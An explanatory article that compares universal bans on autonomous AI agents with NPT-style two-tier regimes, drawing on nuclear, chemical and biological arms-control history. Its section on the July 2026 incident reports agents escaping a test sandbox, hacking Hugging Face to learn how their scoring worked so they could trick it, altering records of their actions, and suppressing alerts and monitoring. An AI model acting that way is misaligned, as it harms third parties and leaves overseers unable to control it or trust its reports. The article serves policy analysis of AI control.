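# Universal bans on autonomous AI agents as an alternative to two-tier regimes

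## Two-tier regimes, universal bans and AI agents

A universal ban on autonomous AI agents would forbid everyone, including the most powerful states, from running AI systems that pursue goals over many steps without a person approving each step. The main alternative is a two-tier regime, which lets a few named holders keep a technology that everyone else must go without. Both designs come from arms control. Governments built a two-tier regime for nuclear weapons and universal bans for chemical and biological weapons, and people who want to govern AI by treaty borrow from both.

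Supporters of two-tier regimes and supporters of universal bans both fear that an AI agent could escape human control and do serious damage. They disagree about whether somebody must keep agents to stop this.

### Two designs from arms control

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, uses a cutoff date to classify its members. The treaty text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, which exploded its first device in 1945, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken) in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. No other state can ever qualify, so India and Pakistan, which tested weapons later and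 have never joined, could enter the treaty only by giving up their weapons.

The two groups have different duties. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (UNODA) obliges each of the five nuclear-weapon states not to transfer the weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to help any other state make or acquire them. The article does not stop the five from keeping their own. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and in exchange get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Scher (2025) described that access as compensation in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The five also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members have long complained about how slowly they are doing so.

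Inspections also distinguish between states with and without nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits civil power plants and research reactors to make sure that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to military programmes.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban every party from developing or stockpiling these weapons. Neither treaty has a tier of permitted holders, whether named in a list or defined by a cut-off date. The United States and Luxembourg are equally forbidden to keep a stock of the nerve gas sarin for use in war. Diplomats call such a rule non-discriminatory.

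A ban is "universal" here if it imposes the same duties on every state it binds, however many states join. The NPT is a two-tier treaty even though almost every state belongs to it (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined). A ban that bound only thirty states, all with identical duties, would still be universal, although it would have an obvious gap in coverage.

### Agents, services and rogue agents

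An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells agents for household and office use under the name "dots". *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI announcement from December 2026, describes a customer who bought a television a few weeks before its price fell by $300. The dot finds the lower price, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the customer approves. A system that asks for permission at some steps but not others, as the dot does here, is still an agent.

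Other products require less supervision where money is involved. Muse, an agent from Meta, can browse, choose and check out on a shopper's behalf, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026).

An AI service, by contrast, does a bounded task on request and then stops, and people decide what to do with the result. Someone who asks an AI system to translate a letter from a foreign tax office is using a service. The system returns the translation, and the reader decides whether to pay, appeal or ignore the letter. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use an OpenAI agent, draws a similar contrast between older chatbots, where a user asks and the model replies, and tools to which a user can delegate a task of many steps. Many products fall between the two, which makes it harder to draft a ban.

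A rogue agent is one acting outside the control of any person or body entitled to stop it. For example, a shopping agent might copy its software to a rented server, and the copy might keep placing orders after the owner closes the account. The owner could not turn the copy off, and the server company might not know what it was hosting. An agent that a thief has copied and runs in secret is also rogue, because the thief has no right to it and those who do can no longer control it. An agent that buys the wrong television by mistake is not rogue, because its owner can still turn it off.

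An enforcer is a state or body that detects and stops violations. In a two-tier regime for AI, the enforcer would keep AI agents for that purpose.

### How an agent runs

An agent is usually a trained model, which produces text and decisions, plus ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. If the job is to find a flat to rent, the software sends the model that goal, a list of available tools (a web browser, an email account) and a record of everything done so far. The model outputs an instruction, such as to open a page of listings. The software carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model's output marks the job as finished or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

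A translation service may use the same model as an AI agent, but its software calls the model once, passes the reply to a person and stops. The difference between a service and an agent can therefore be just the tools and the loop that calls the model repeatedly, which a competent programmer can write in an afternoon. A government that outlawed agents but permitted services would leave the model, the most expensive component of an agent, legally available.

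That component is made by a process called training. Large numbers of specialised chips process text and other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. Running the finished model is called inference. The model's numbers stay fixed during inference, and each turn of an agent's loop runs inference again.

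Training an AI model and running it (inference) leave different traces. In a common training method that Scher described, groups of chips (say 64 in each) process separate portions of the data and exchange their adjustments at every step, so the groups need fast connections to one another. Inference needs very little traffic between groups. Large sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much as an average home, and a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. Running a single agent takes a tiny fraction of that power.

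Much of the thinking about AI treaties has concentrated on training because it is easier to observe than inference. The draft treaty that Scher presented would prohibit large training runs, monitor medium ones and, in its basic version, leave inference unrestricted. Scher added that this arrangement suits a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, and that if somebody has, the line has to be drawn elsewhere. A ban on agents would have to govern inference from the start, because agents run on models that companies have already trained.

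### Agents in daily use

Such a ban would also take away tools that tens of millions of people use. In September 2026 OpenAI counted more than 35 million weekly users of its agent products ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI claimed overall in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Johnston and colleagues, most of them OpenAI staff with access to its usage data, found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development, the field for which OpenAI first built it.

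Household use is newer. CBS News reported in *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* that Muse topped Apple's App Store in September, even though Sataua says most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI, citing improved efficiency, extended dots to a cheaper subscription in December.

No universal ban on agents is in force. OpenAI openly offers dots to subscribers worldwide, including those in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which it could not do if the major powers had outlawed agents. The draft treaty in Scher's talk would place strict limits on training and research, but its basic version would allow the agents now on sale to keep running.

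### What a two-tier regime for agents would look like

An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would let a small number of states run autonomous agents, perhaps just the United States and China, perhaps more. All other states would renounce them, accept inspection of their data centres and receive AI services in return, much as states without nuclear weapons receive help with nuclear power. Governments own the world's nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build and run most advanced AI, as Scher pointed out. Each state allowed to run agents would therefore have to decide whether its companies could run them too.

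In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared arrangements of this kind for AI in general. They call the NPT model, with added norms on how the holders may use the technology, "NPT+", and they judge it the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful technologies of military value. One alternative is for states to agree to restrict the development and use of AI and verify one another's compliance. A universal ban would be an agreement of this type. The other is to hand the technology to an international monopoly, an idea that many scholars and policymakers favoured for atomic energy in the early nuclear era. A monopoly is a two-tier regime with a single holder. They argue that it would need less intrusive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. They thought it was too soon to say which of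 the three options was most feasible.

Besides precedent, there is an argument for two tiers that is specific to agents. It is that however good the rules are, an agent will sooner or later go rogue, through an accident, a theft or a party that cheats. Agents can work at all hours, copy themselves and act in many places at once, faster than any human team could follow, so only other agents could find a rogue one and shut it down in time. Somebody must therefore keep agents ready, but the number of holders should be small because each one adds a risk of accident or abuse.

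The conclusion depends on the claim that only agents can stop agents, which a reader can doubt while still accepting the opening step. Nuclear inspection suggests that an enforcer does not always need to possess what it looks for. The IAEA can do its work without owning bombs because plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off measurable signatures, and inspectors can detect minute traces of them. But Afina and Lewis use the same facts to argue that the nuclear model suits AI badly, because AI is mostly software, leaves no comparable trace, and is even harder to contain when released as open source. If they are right, it would be hard to keep agents out of the lower tier under a two-tier regime, or away from everyone under a universal ban.

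Their objection gives some support to the case for armed enforcers, since a regime that can prevent fewer rogue agents must be able to stop more of them, but it does not settle how to stop them. Without running an agent, people could cut the power to a data centre, revoke stolen passwords, isolate a network or use AI services to search for signs of intrusion. Whether those methods would be fast enough depends on how capable the rogue agent is and how much warning the defenders get.

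The choice between the two designs thus depends on whether a ban could bind the enforcers, the states with the most to lose by giving up their agents and the best means of refusing. If it could, and no one was allowed to run agents, it also depends on who would defend the world against any agents that were run illegally.

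## The case for binding the enforcers too

A two-tier regime depends on trusting a few holders with agents that everyone else must give up. Supporters of a universal ban doubt that the holders could keep control of their agents, that other states would accept the arrangement, and that anyone should have so much power. They also argue that a rule without exceptions is easier to enforce.

### Holders can lose control of their agents

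An enforcer that uses agents to hunt rogue agents needs very capable ones. They must be good at getting into other people's computers, because rogue agents may hide there, and they may have to work in large numbers. If an experienced and well-funded developer can lose control of such agents, an enforcer could too. A two-tier regime would then preserve part of the danger that justified it. The best evidence for this argument is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

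OpenAI was testing its models' computer security skills when the agents escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not find out for about a week. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

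Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned. The investigators counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, Forlini reports, and found that 700 of the agents joined the attack. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it. Many press accounts said the agents were after the test answers, but the investigators concluded that they could already produce answers. Some agents also altered records of what they had done.

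These agents are a borderline case of rogue agents, because OpenAI could presumably have shut them down at any point if it had known what they were doing. But an owner's power to stop an agent protects no one while the owner is unaware of the attack. The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products because they were still in internal testing, and an enforcer would have to test unfinished agents too.

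Other leading developers have had similar incidents. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, a news analysis from September 2026, reports that agents from Meta and Anthropic, which makes Claude, hacked companies after staff mistakenly gave the agents internet access during tests. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

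Governments have responded as if this were a problem of bad safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

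The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and could open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers break-ins that happened during tests. A two-tier treaty with the same exemption would leave the enforcers unregulated during testing, which is when OpenAI lost control.

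The obvious objection to binding enforcers is that a treaty could instead hold them to much stricter safeguards than OpenAI had. OpenAI was testing hundreds of agents in a commercial race, whereas an official enforcer could run fewer, more slowly and under constant watch. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mehta (2026) blames flaws in the labs' security practices and in AI regulation, and both seem fixable. OpenAI has already promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. The International Bar Association reports that Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks anything resembling an escape attempt.

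The objection depends on safeguards good enough to work for every holder, year after year. Suppose that five holders each have an independent 2% chance per year of a serious loss of control. Over ten years that makes 50 holder-years, and the chance of at least one serious accident is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If stricter rules cut the annual risk to 0.1%, the ten-year figure falls to about 5%. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

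Such safeguards may not be available yet. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Axios, 2026). In October, three months after the break-in, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which Bonta cites in the California lawsuit. Isolation is the most reliable safeguard but the one an enforcer could use least, because an agent needs internet access to pursue a rogue copy online.

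Outside scrutiny would be harder too. The METR and Redwood researchers worked on OpenAI's premises with records the company supplied, and it asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. It deserves credit for letting outsiders in at all. A great power whose agents had escaped during a secret operation might well refuse to let them in.

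The July incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of hundreds of agents without noticing. It is weaker evidence about a small, specialised enforcer, since none exists. Even a careless enforcer might prevent more harm than it causes if stopping agents requires other agents.

### Consent from states without agents

A single agent needs so little computing power that somebody could run one in almost any country. To enforce a ban, governments everywhere would have to let inspectors into data centres, hand over records and prosecute their own citizens. Supporters of universality argue that governments will do this more willingly for a rule that also binds the states that wrote it than for a two-tier regime that exempts them.

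Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline for disarming. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the parties must conclude such negotiations as well as start them. American officials have read the article more narrowly, as a duty to try.

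Thirty years later the dispute continues. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, accuses the five nuclear-weapon states of failing to meet "their most basic Article VI disarmament obligations". It points to sharply rising spending on nuclear weapons and the expiry of the last treaties that capped the largest arsenals.

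India refused to sign the NPT in 1968 and has called the treaty discriminatory ever since. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, described the system as nuclear apartheid. India also had a security motive. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. An equal treaty would have removed India's legal complaint, but it would have dealt with the security problem only if China had actually disarmed.

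The NPT is a weak warning against two-tier regimes, because almost every country joined it. About 190 states accepted its openly unequal terms, and most have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. A country with no plans for a bomb could resent the five recognised nuclear powers and still have good reason to join, since the treaty restrained its neighbours and opened the way to civil nuclear technology.

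Recent failures at NPT meetings do not refute this. Diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in spring 2026 to review the treaty and could not agree on a final document, the third such failure in a row. But the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) records that members voiced general support for the treaty throughout. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. The deadlocks should therefore not be read as revolts over Article VI.

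It is less clear that states would accept a similar deal for AI agents. Most governments never wanted a nuclear weapon, whereas businesses and households in many countries already use agents. A state with the sole right to run agents might also outperform its neighbours at accounting and drug research, which warheads do not help with, so states in the lower tier would feel the inequality every day.

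There is already some evidence of resentment. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises research and a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes how the US government blocked access to Fable, one of Anthropic's models. The main reaction abroad was concern that Washington had a "kill switch" over AI models, and the episode made other countries more eager for AI they control themselves.

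The same memo poses a problem for supporters of a universal ban. Rogue agents have not been central to these countries' debates about AI. Their governments worry more about dependence on foreign companies and want reliable access to AI. A universal ban would treat all countries equally, but it would deny these countries agents they want. A two-tier regime could at least offer them assured access to powerful AI services in return for safety commitments. According to the memo, mistrust of American promises is a major obstacle to such a bargain. States that expect the holders to break their promises might prefer a ban that applies to everyone, but the memo does not show that they do.

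Nuclear weapons also provide a test of what an equal ban can achieve without the powerful states. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, forbids all its members to have nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state may join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal by a deadline. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out: the five in the NPT's upper tier plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. So have the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection.

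The members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged every country outside the treaty to ratify it (allAfrica, 2026). The members adopted a declaration that rejects nuclear deterrence and calls on all other countries to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear testing and use, but *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that they did not settle its long-term funding. The Arms Control Association, which shares the treaty's aim, told the delegates that the treaty had not put enough pressure on the nuclear-armed states.

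India's absence shows that states do not always join the equal treaty they say they want. For decades India complained that the NPT discriminated between states, but when other governments wrote a treaty that did not, India stayed out and kept its weapons.

A universal ban on AI agents would appeal most to states with little to give up. The United States and China would have to give up far more than Luxembourg, and if those two stayed out, the most capable agents would keep running. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. If agents are such a technology, a universal ban could win the consent of many small states but lose that of the few whose participation matters most.

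### Power in the hands of the holders

Agents could be dangerous even if they always did what their owners wanted. They can gather intelligence, write software, trade and do research, so a state with the sole right to run them would gain an advantage over other states in many areas unrelated to stopping rogue agents. Other states could not restore the balance by building their own agents, because the treaty would forbid it. Supporters of a universal ban conclude that no state should have this privilege, however well it secures its agents.

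A treaty could permit enforcers to use agents only for enforcement, but that limit would be hard to police. If an enforcer sent agents into a foreign telecoms network to look for a rogue agent, they could also read ministers' emails. The foreign government would see the intrusion but could not easily tell whether the agents were enforcing the treaty or spying. If it complained, the enforcer could cite the treaty as justification.

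The privilege could also change politics inside the holder's own country. Today, a government that wants to spy on its opponents needs many people to listen to calls, read files and write reports, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. Agents could do much of that work. A court or opposition party that used its own agents to examine what the government's agents had been doing would be breaking the law.

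Private companies might share in this power. The International Bar Association quotes Fiona Phillips, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cyber security, on "an imbalance of power" between developers and governments, with governments lacking the developers' expertise and not knowing what happens inside the models. If a permitted state let a company control its agents, as the United States does now, the treaty would protect that company from almost all competition.

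There is little direct evidence for the argument, because no state has ever had a legal monopoly on agents. The closest evidence is a forecast by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that the United States will gain "unprecedented insight and international leverage" if the best American models pull far ahead of those that anyone can download. That forecast is about a lead in an open market, which competitors could still narrow. A two-tier treaty would forbid them from trying to narrow a lead in agents.

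A universal ban would leave much of this power in place. People could still use AI services, and American and Chinese companies would still own many of the best models behind them. The US government could still cut off another country's access, as it did with Fable. The ban would remove only the added advantage of being allowed to run agents when others are not.

### A rule without exceptions

When inspectors find an agent under a two-tier regime, they have to work out who owns it before they know whether it is illegal. A universal ban removes that step because every agent is illegal, which should make the ban quicker to enforce and harder to evade.

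Suppose a server company in Singapore notices an unknown agent moving through its machines. Under a two-tier regime, it might be a rogue agent, or it might belong to the United States and be hunting one. Singapore would have to ask Washington, which might not want to discuss a secret operation, and the agent would keep working in the meantime. Under a universal ban, the company could shut it down at once.

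The July incident shows that even an AI agent's owner can be unsure who owns it. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it thought it might be a victim of the attack, and OpenAI needed three more days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. An inspector from another country would probably have needed longer.

The holders could reduce the confusion by registering their agents, so that inspectors could check any agent they found against a list. But an enforcer would have good reason to keep its most useful agents off a list that others could read, and someone might steal a registered one. A universal ban, however, is only as simple as its definition of an agent, because inspectors would still have to tell agents from permitted AI services. Any exemption for defensive research would again require them to establish who owns an agent and why.

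### Equal rules and unequal enforcers

A serious objection to the arguments from power and from simplicity is that a treaty can impose the same duties on every country without giving every country the same ability to enforce them. If inspectors found an illegal agent in a small country, the United States could threaten sanctions, block chip exports or bomb the data centre, but the small country could do little except protest if they found one in Virginia.

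The 2026 NPT conference showed how this can look to the weaker side. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran and some other states complained that the United States and Israel, both of which have nuclear weapons, had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. The American delegation insisted that the final document say Iran could never acquire a nuclear weapon. Other governments wanted the conference to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. But an equal treaty would not have given Iran the means to punish the United States for a violation.

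Institutions often give the strongest states more say as well. The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, and the same five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, where each can veto sanctions. Even the draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes a US-China council.

This objection weakens the argument about concentrated power without defeating it. The United States would have its air force and its influence over the chip trade under either design, but only a two-tier regime would add a legal monopoly on agents, perhaps shared with China. The objection weakens the argument from simplicity more, because a clear rule helps only if somebody acts on it. Governments that would shut down an unknown agent within minutes might hesitate for weeks if they suspected it was American.

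A universal ban would give weaker states a right they lack under the NPT. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA visits only sites that their governments have volunteered. A ban with the same inspection rules for everyone would let Nigeria or Brazil demand an inspection of an American data centre. The United States might refuse, but that would break the treaty, whereas the NPT allows nuclear-weapon states to keep inspectors away from their warheads.

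## What the chemical and biological weapons conventions require of great powers

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) may demand an inspection of any site in any other member state, including the United States, Russia and China. Nigeria and Brazil, for example, can already demand inspections of American chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) binds the same great powers to an equally broad ban, but it has no inspectors.

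Nearly every state belongs to both treaties. The CWC has 193 members, and *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) lists the four countries outside it as Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The BWC has 189 members, according to Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention*. Egypt and Israel are also outside the BWC, as are Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia and Syria. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined both treaties, although France and China did not join the BWC until 1984.

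### A prohibition defined by purpose

In Article I of the CWC, each member promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also promises not to make military preparations to use them or help anyone else do any of these things. It must destroy the weapons it owns, the factories that made them and any weapons it abandoned in another member's territory. Under this last duty, Japan is still digging up shells its army left in China in the Second World War.

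Article I of the BWC bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The article leaves out their use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited.

Both treaties had to ban weapons without banning the chemicals and microbes that industry and medicine need. Phosgene, for example, killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The treaties therefore use a general purpose criterion, which bans or allows an item according to the purpose it is held for. Under the CWC, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The BWC applies the same test to microbes and toxins, banning those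 "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

Because inspectors cannot see intentions, both treaties also require the type and quantity of a material to fit its stated purpose, which inspectors can check. A hospital laboratory can justify holding a few milligrams of the poison ricin for cancer research, but not a tonne.

The criterion also keeps the ban up to date, because it covers newly invented poisons without a treaty amendment. The CWC's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which chemicals a government must declare and open to inspection, but they do not limit the ban. Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were not on the schedules until 2020, but holding them as weapons had been illegal for every member since the treaty took effect in 1997.

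This flexibility also lets a state hold large amounts of a legal chemical and quickly turn it into a weapon. Chlorine is the clearest example, because cities use it to disinfect water and no inspector would object to finding it.

### Declaring and destroying the stockpiles

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons. The treaty's verification annex, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reproduces in *Declarations*, requires the state to give the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site, a map showing the bunkers, and the type, calibre and number of the munitions. The state must also report transfers of more than a tonne of a chemical in any year since 1946 and name the countries involved. Inspectors then visit the sites, count the weapons and put seals on them. Until the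 weapons are destroyed, the state may maintain them but may not replace the chemicals inside.

Eight states declared stockpiles: the United States, Russia, India, Albania, Libya, Iraq, Syria and one that asked the OPCW not to name it, widely understood to be South Korea. The eight declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total.

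The annex allowed ten years to destroy weapons filled with Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no civilian use, and five years to destroy all other chemical weapons. It split the ten years into four stages, each with a percentage to destroy, so that large and small holders would reach zero together and no country would have to disarm before its rival. If Russia and the United States had both destroyed exactly 45% on time, Russia's lead would have shrunk from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600, and each could have watched the other's progress before going further.

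In practice both countries fell far behind.

| Deadline | Share to destroy | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1% | Met | Missed; reached in 2003 |
| April 2002 | 20% | Met | Missed; reached in 2007 |
| April 2004 | 45% | Missed; reached in 2007 | Missed; reached in 2009 |
| April 2007 | 100% | Missed | Missed |
| April 2012 (final limit) | 100% | About 90% | Just over 60% |
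| Actual completion | | July 2023 | September 2017 |

The delays in Russia and the United States appear to have come from cost and local opposition rather than a wish to keep a usable arsenal. Russia could not afford the work in the 1990s, and the United States and other governments paid for part of it. In the United States, people living near the depots objected to incinerators, and Congress made the army develop other methods for the last two sites. The American programme cost roughly $40 billion. The treaty forbids the cheap methods, which are dumping the weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits.

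The missed deadlines were still breaches, because the annex allows extensions but "in no case" beyond 15 years after the treaty took effect, which meant 29 April 2012. A few months before that date, the members told the late states to finish as soon as possible, publish a target date and report regularly on progress, but imposed no penalty. The vote was 101 to 1, with only Iran against, and it is unclear whether the members would have been as patient if Iran had been the one running late.

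The destruction of declared chemical weapons finished on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, a rocket filled with sarin. OPCW (2023) confirmed that every chemical weapon its members had declared was gone. William LaPlante, a senior Pentagon official, said that no international body had ever before verified the destruction of a whole category of declared weapons of mass destruction, Israel National News reported. The confirmation covered only declared weapons, and some states may have kept secret reserves, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

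The BWC required much less. Its members had nine months from March 1975 to destroy their biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use, and no one was assigned to check that they did. In January 1976, the heads of US federal departments certified that their own departments had complied. The need for a check was already plain, because a Senate committee had revealed in September 1975 that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, kept in defiance of a presidential order to destroy such stocks.

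### How chemical inspections work

The OPCW runs the CWC's inspection system. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants around the clock until the weapons there had been destroyed. Today most of their routine work is in the civilian chemical industry, where they look for signs that a member is making weapons again.

The first step is an annual declaration by companies that make, process or use certain chemicals. They report to their own government, which passes the information to the OPCW in The Hague. British companies report to DESNZ, the energy department. According to its guidance for companies, the OPCW can inspect most but not all declared plants. Before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 such inspections a year worldwide.

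A routine inspection checks whether a plant's equipment and materials match the government's declaration. Inspectors do not have to prove anyone's intentions. According to an account published by the American Chemical Society (ACS), the host government must bring the team to the site within 12 hours of its arrival in the country. The plant's staff then have up to three hours to brief the inspectors on the layout, the safety rules and any changes since the last declaration. After that, the inspectors tour the plant and compare its records with the declaration, and they may take samples to check for undeclared chemicals.

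A government that is making weapons in secret will not put the factory on its list of sites for routine inspection. The CWC has two procedures for such cases, one of which lets a member with suspicions formally ask another for an explanation, due within ten days. In October 2021, 45 countries used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

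The stronger remedy is a challenge inspection, which can take place at any site in a member state, whether or not the site has been declared. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules. The accuser sends the OPCW its evidence and the boundaries of the site. The OPCW's director-general then picks a team with no nationals of either country. At least 12 hours before the team lands, the director-general must tell the accused state where it is going. The accuser may send an observer.

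The accused state cannot veto the visit. Only the Executive Council, the 41-member body that oversees the OPCW's work, can stop it, by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision, so an accused great power would need 31 votes from other countries to stop the visit.

Once the team lands, the host has up to 36 hours to take it to the edge of the site. If the two sides disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate for another 72 hours. Meanwhile, the host must record every vehicle that leaves, and inspectors may later examine departing vehicles, though not people or private cars. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, which, counting the minimum notice, is five days after the host learned which site was under suspicion.

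Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see, an arrangement known as managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict laboratory tests to a yes-or-no answer about listed chemicals. It may also limit access on constitutional or national security grounds. If it does, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the accuser's concern some other way, and it may not use these exceptions to hide a violation. These terms suit nerve agents, which leave traces on pipes and in soil long after they are removed. They would be almost useless for finding a banned AI agent, because its owner could delete it in minutes and inspectors would have no right to see the computer switched on.

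No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States has for years published reports accusing Russia and Iran of breaking it. In 2003, the OPCW's members first asked it to report on its readiness for such an inspection, and it was still doing so in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025). A challenge could force the accuser to reveal how it obtained its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused would look innocent. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. A government can accuse another publicly without taking any of these risks.

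The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating even though no country has ever requested one. But deterrence depends on governments believing that another country would make the request, and after almost three decades without one, a government planning a secret programme may reasonably doubt it.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The BWC has a support unit of a few officials in Geneva and no inspectors. Members have agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but only about half do so, and nobody checks what they send. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but that does not help with a secret factory whose products no one has used.

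From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added a verification system like the OPCW's. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have made routine visits to these sites, and a member could have requested an investigation of a suspicious one.

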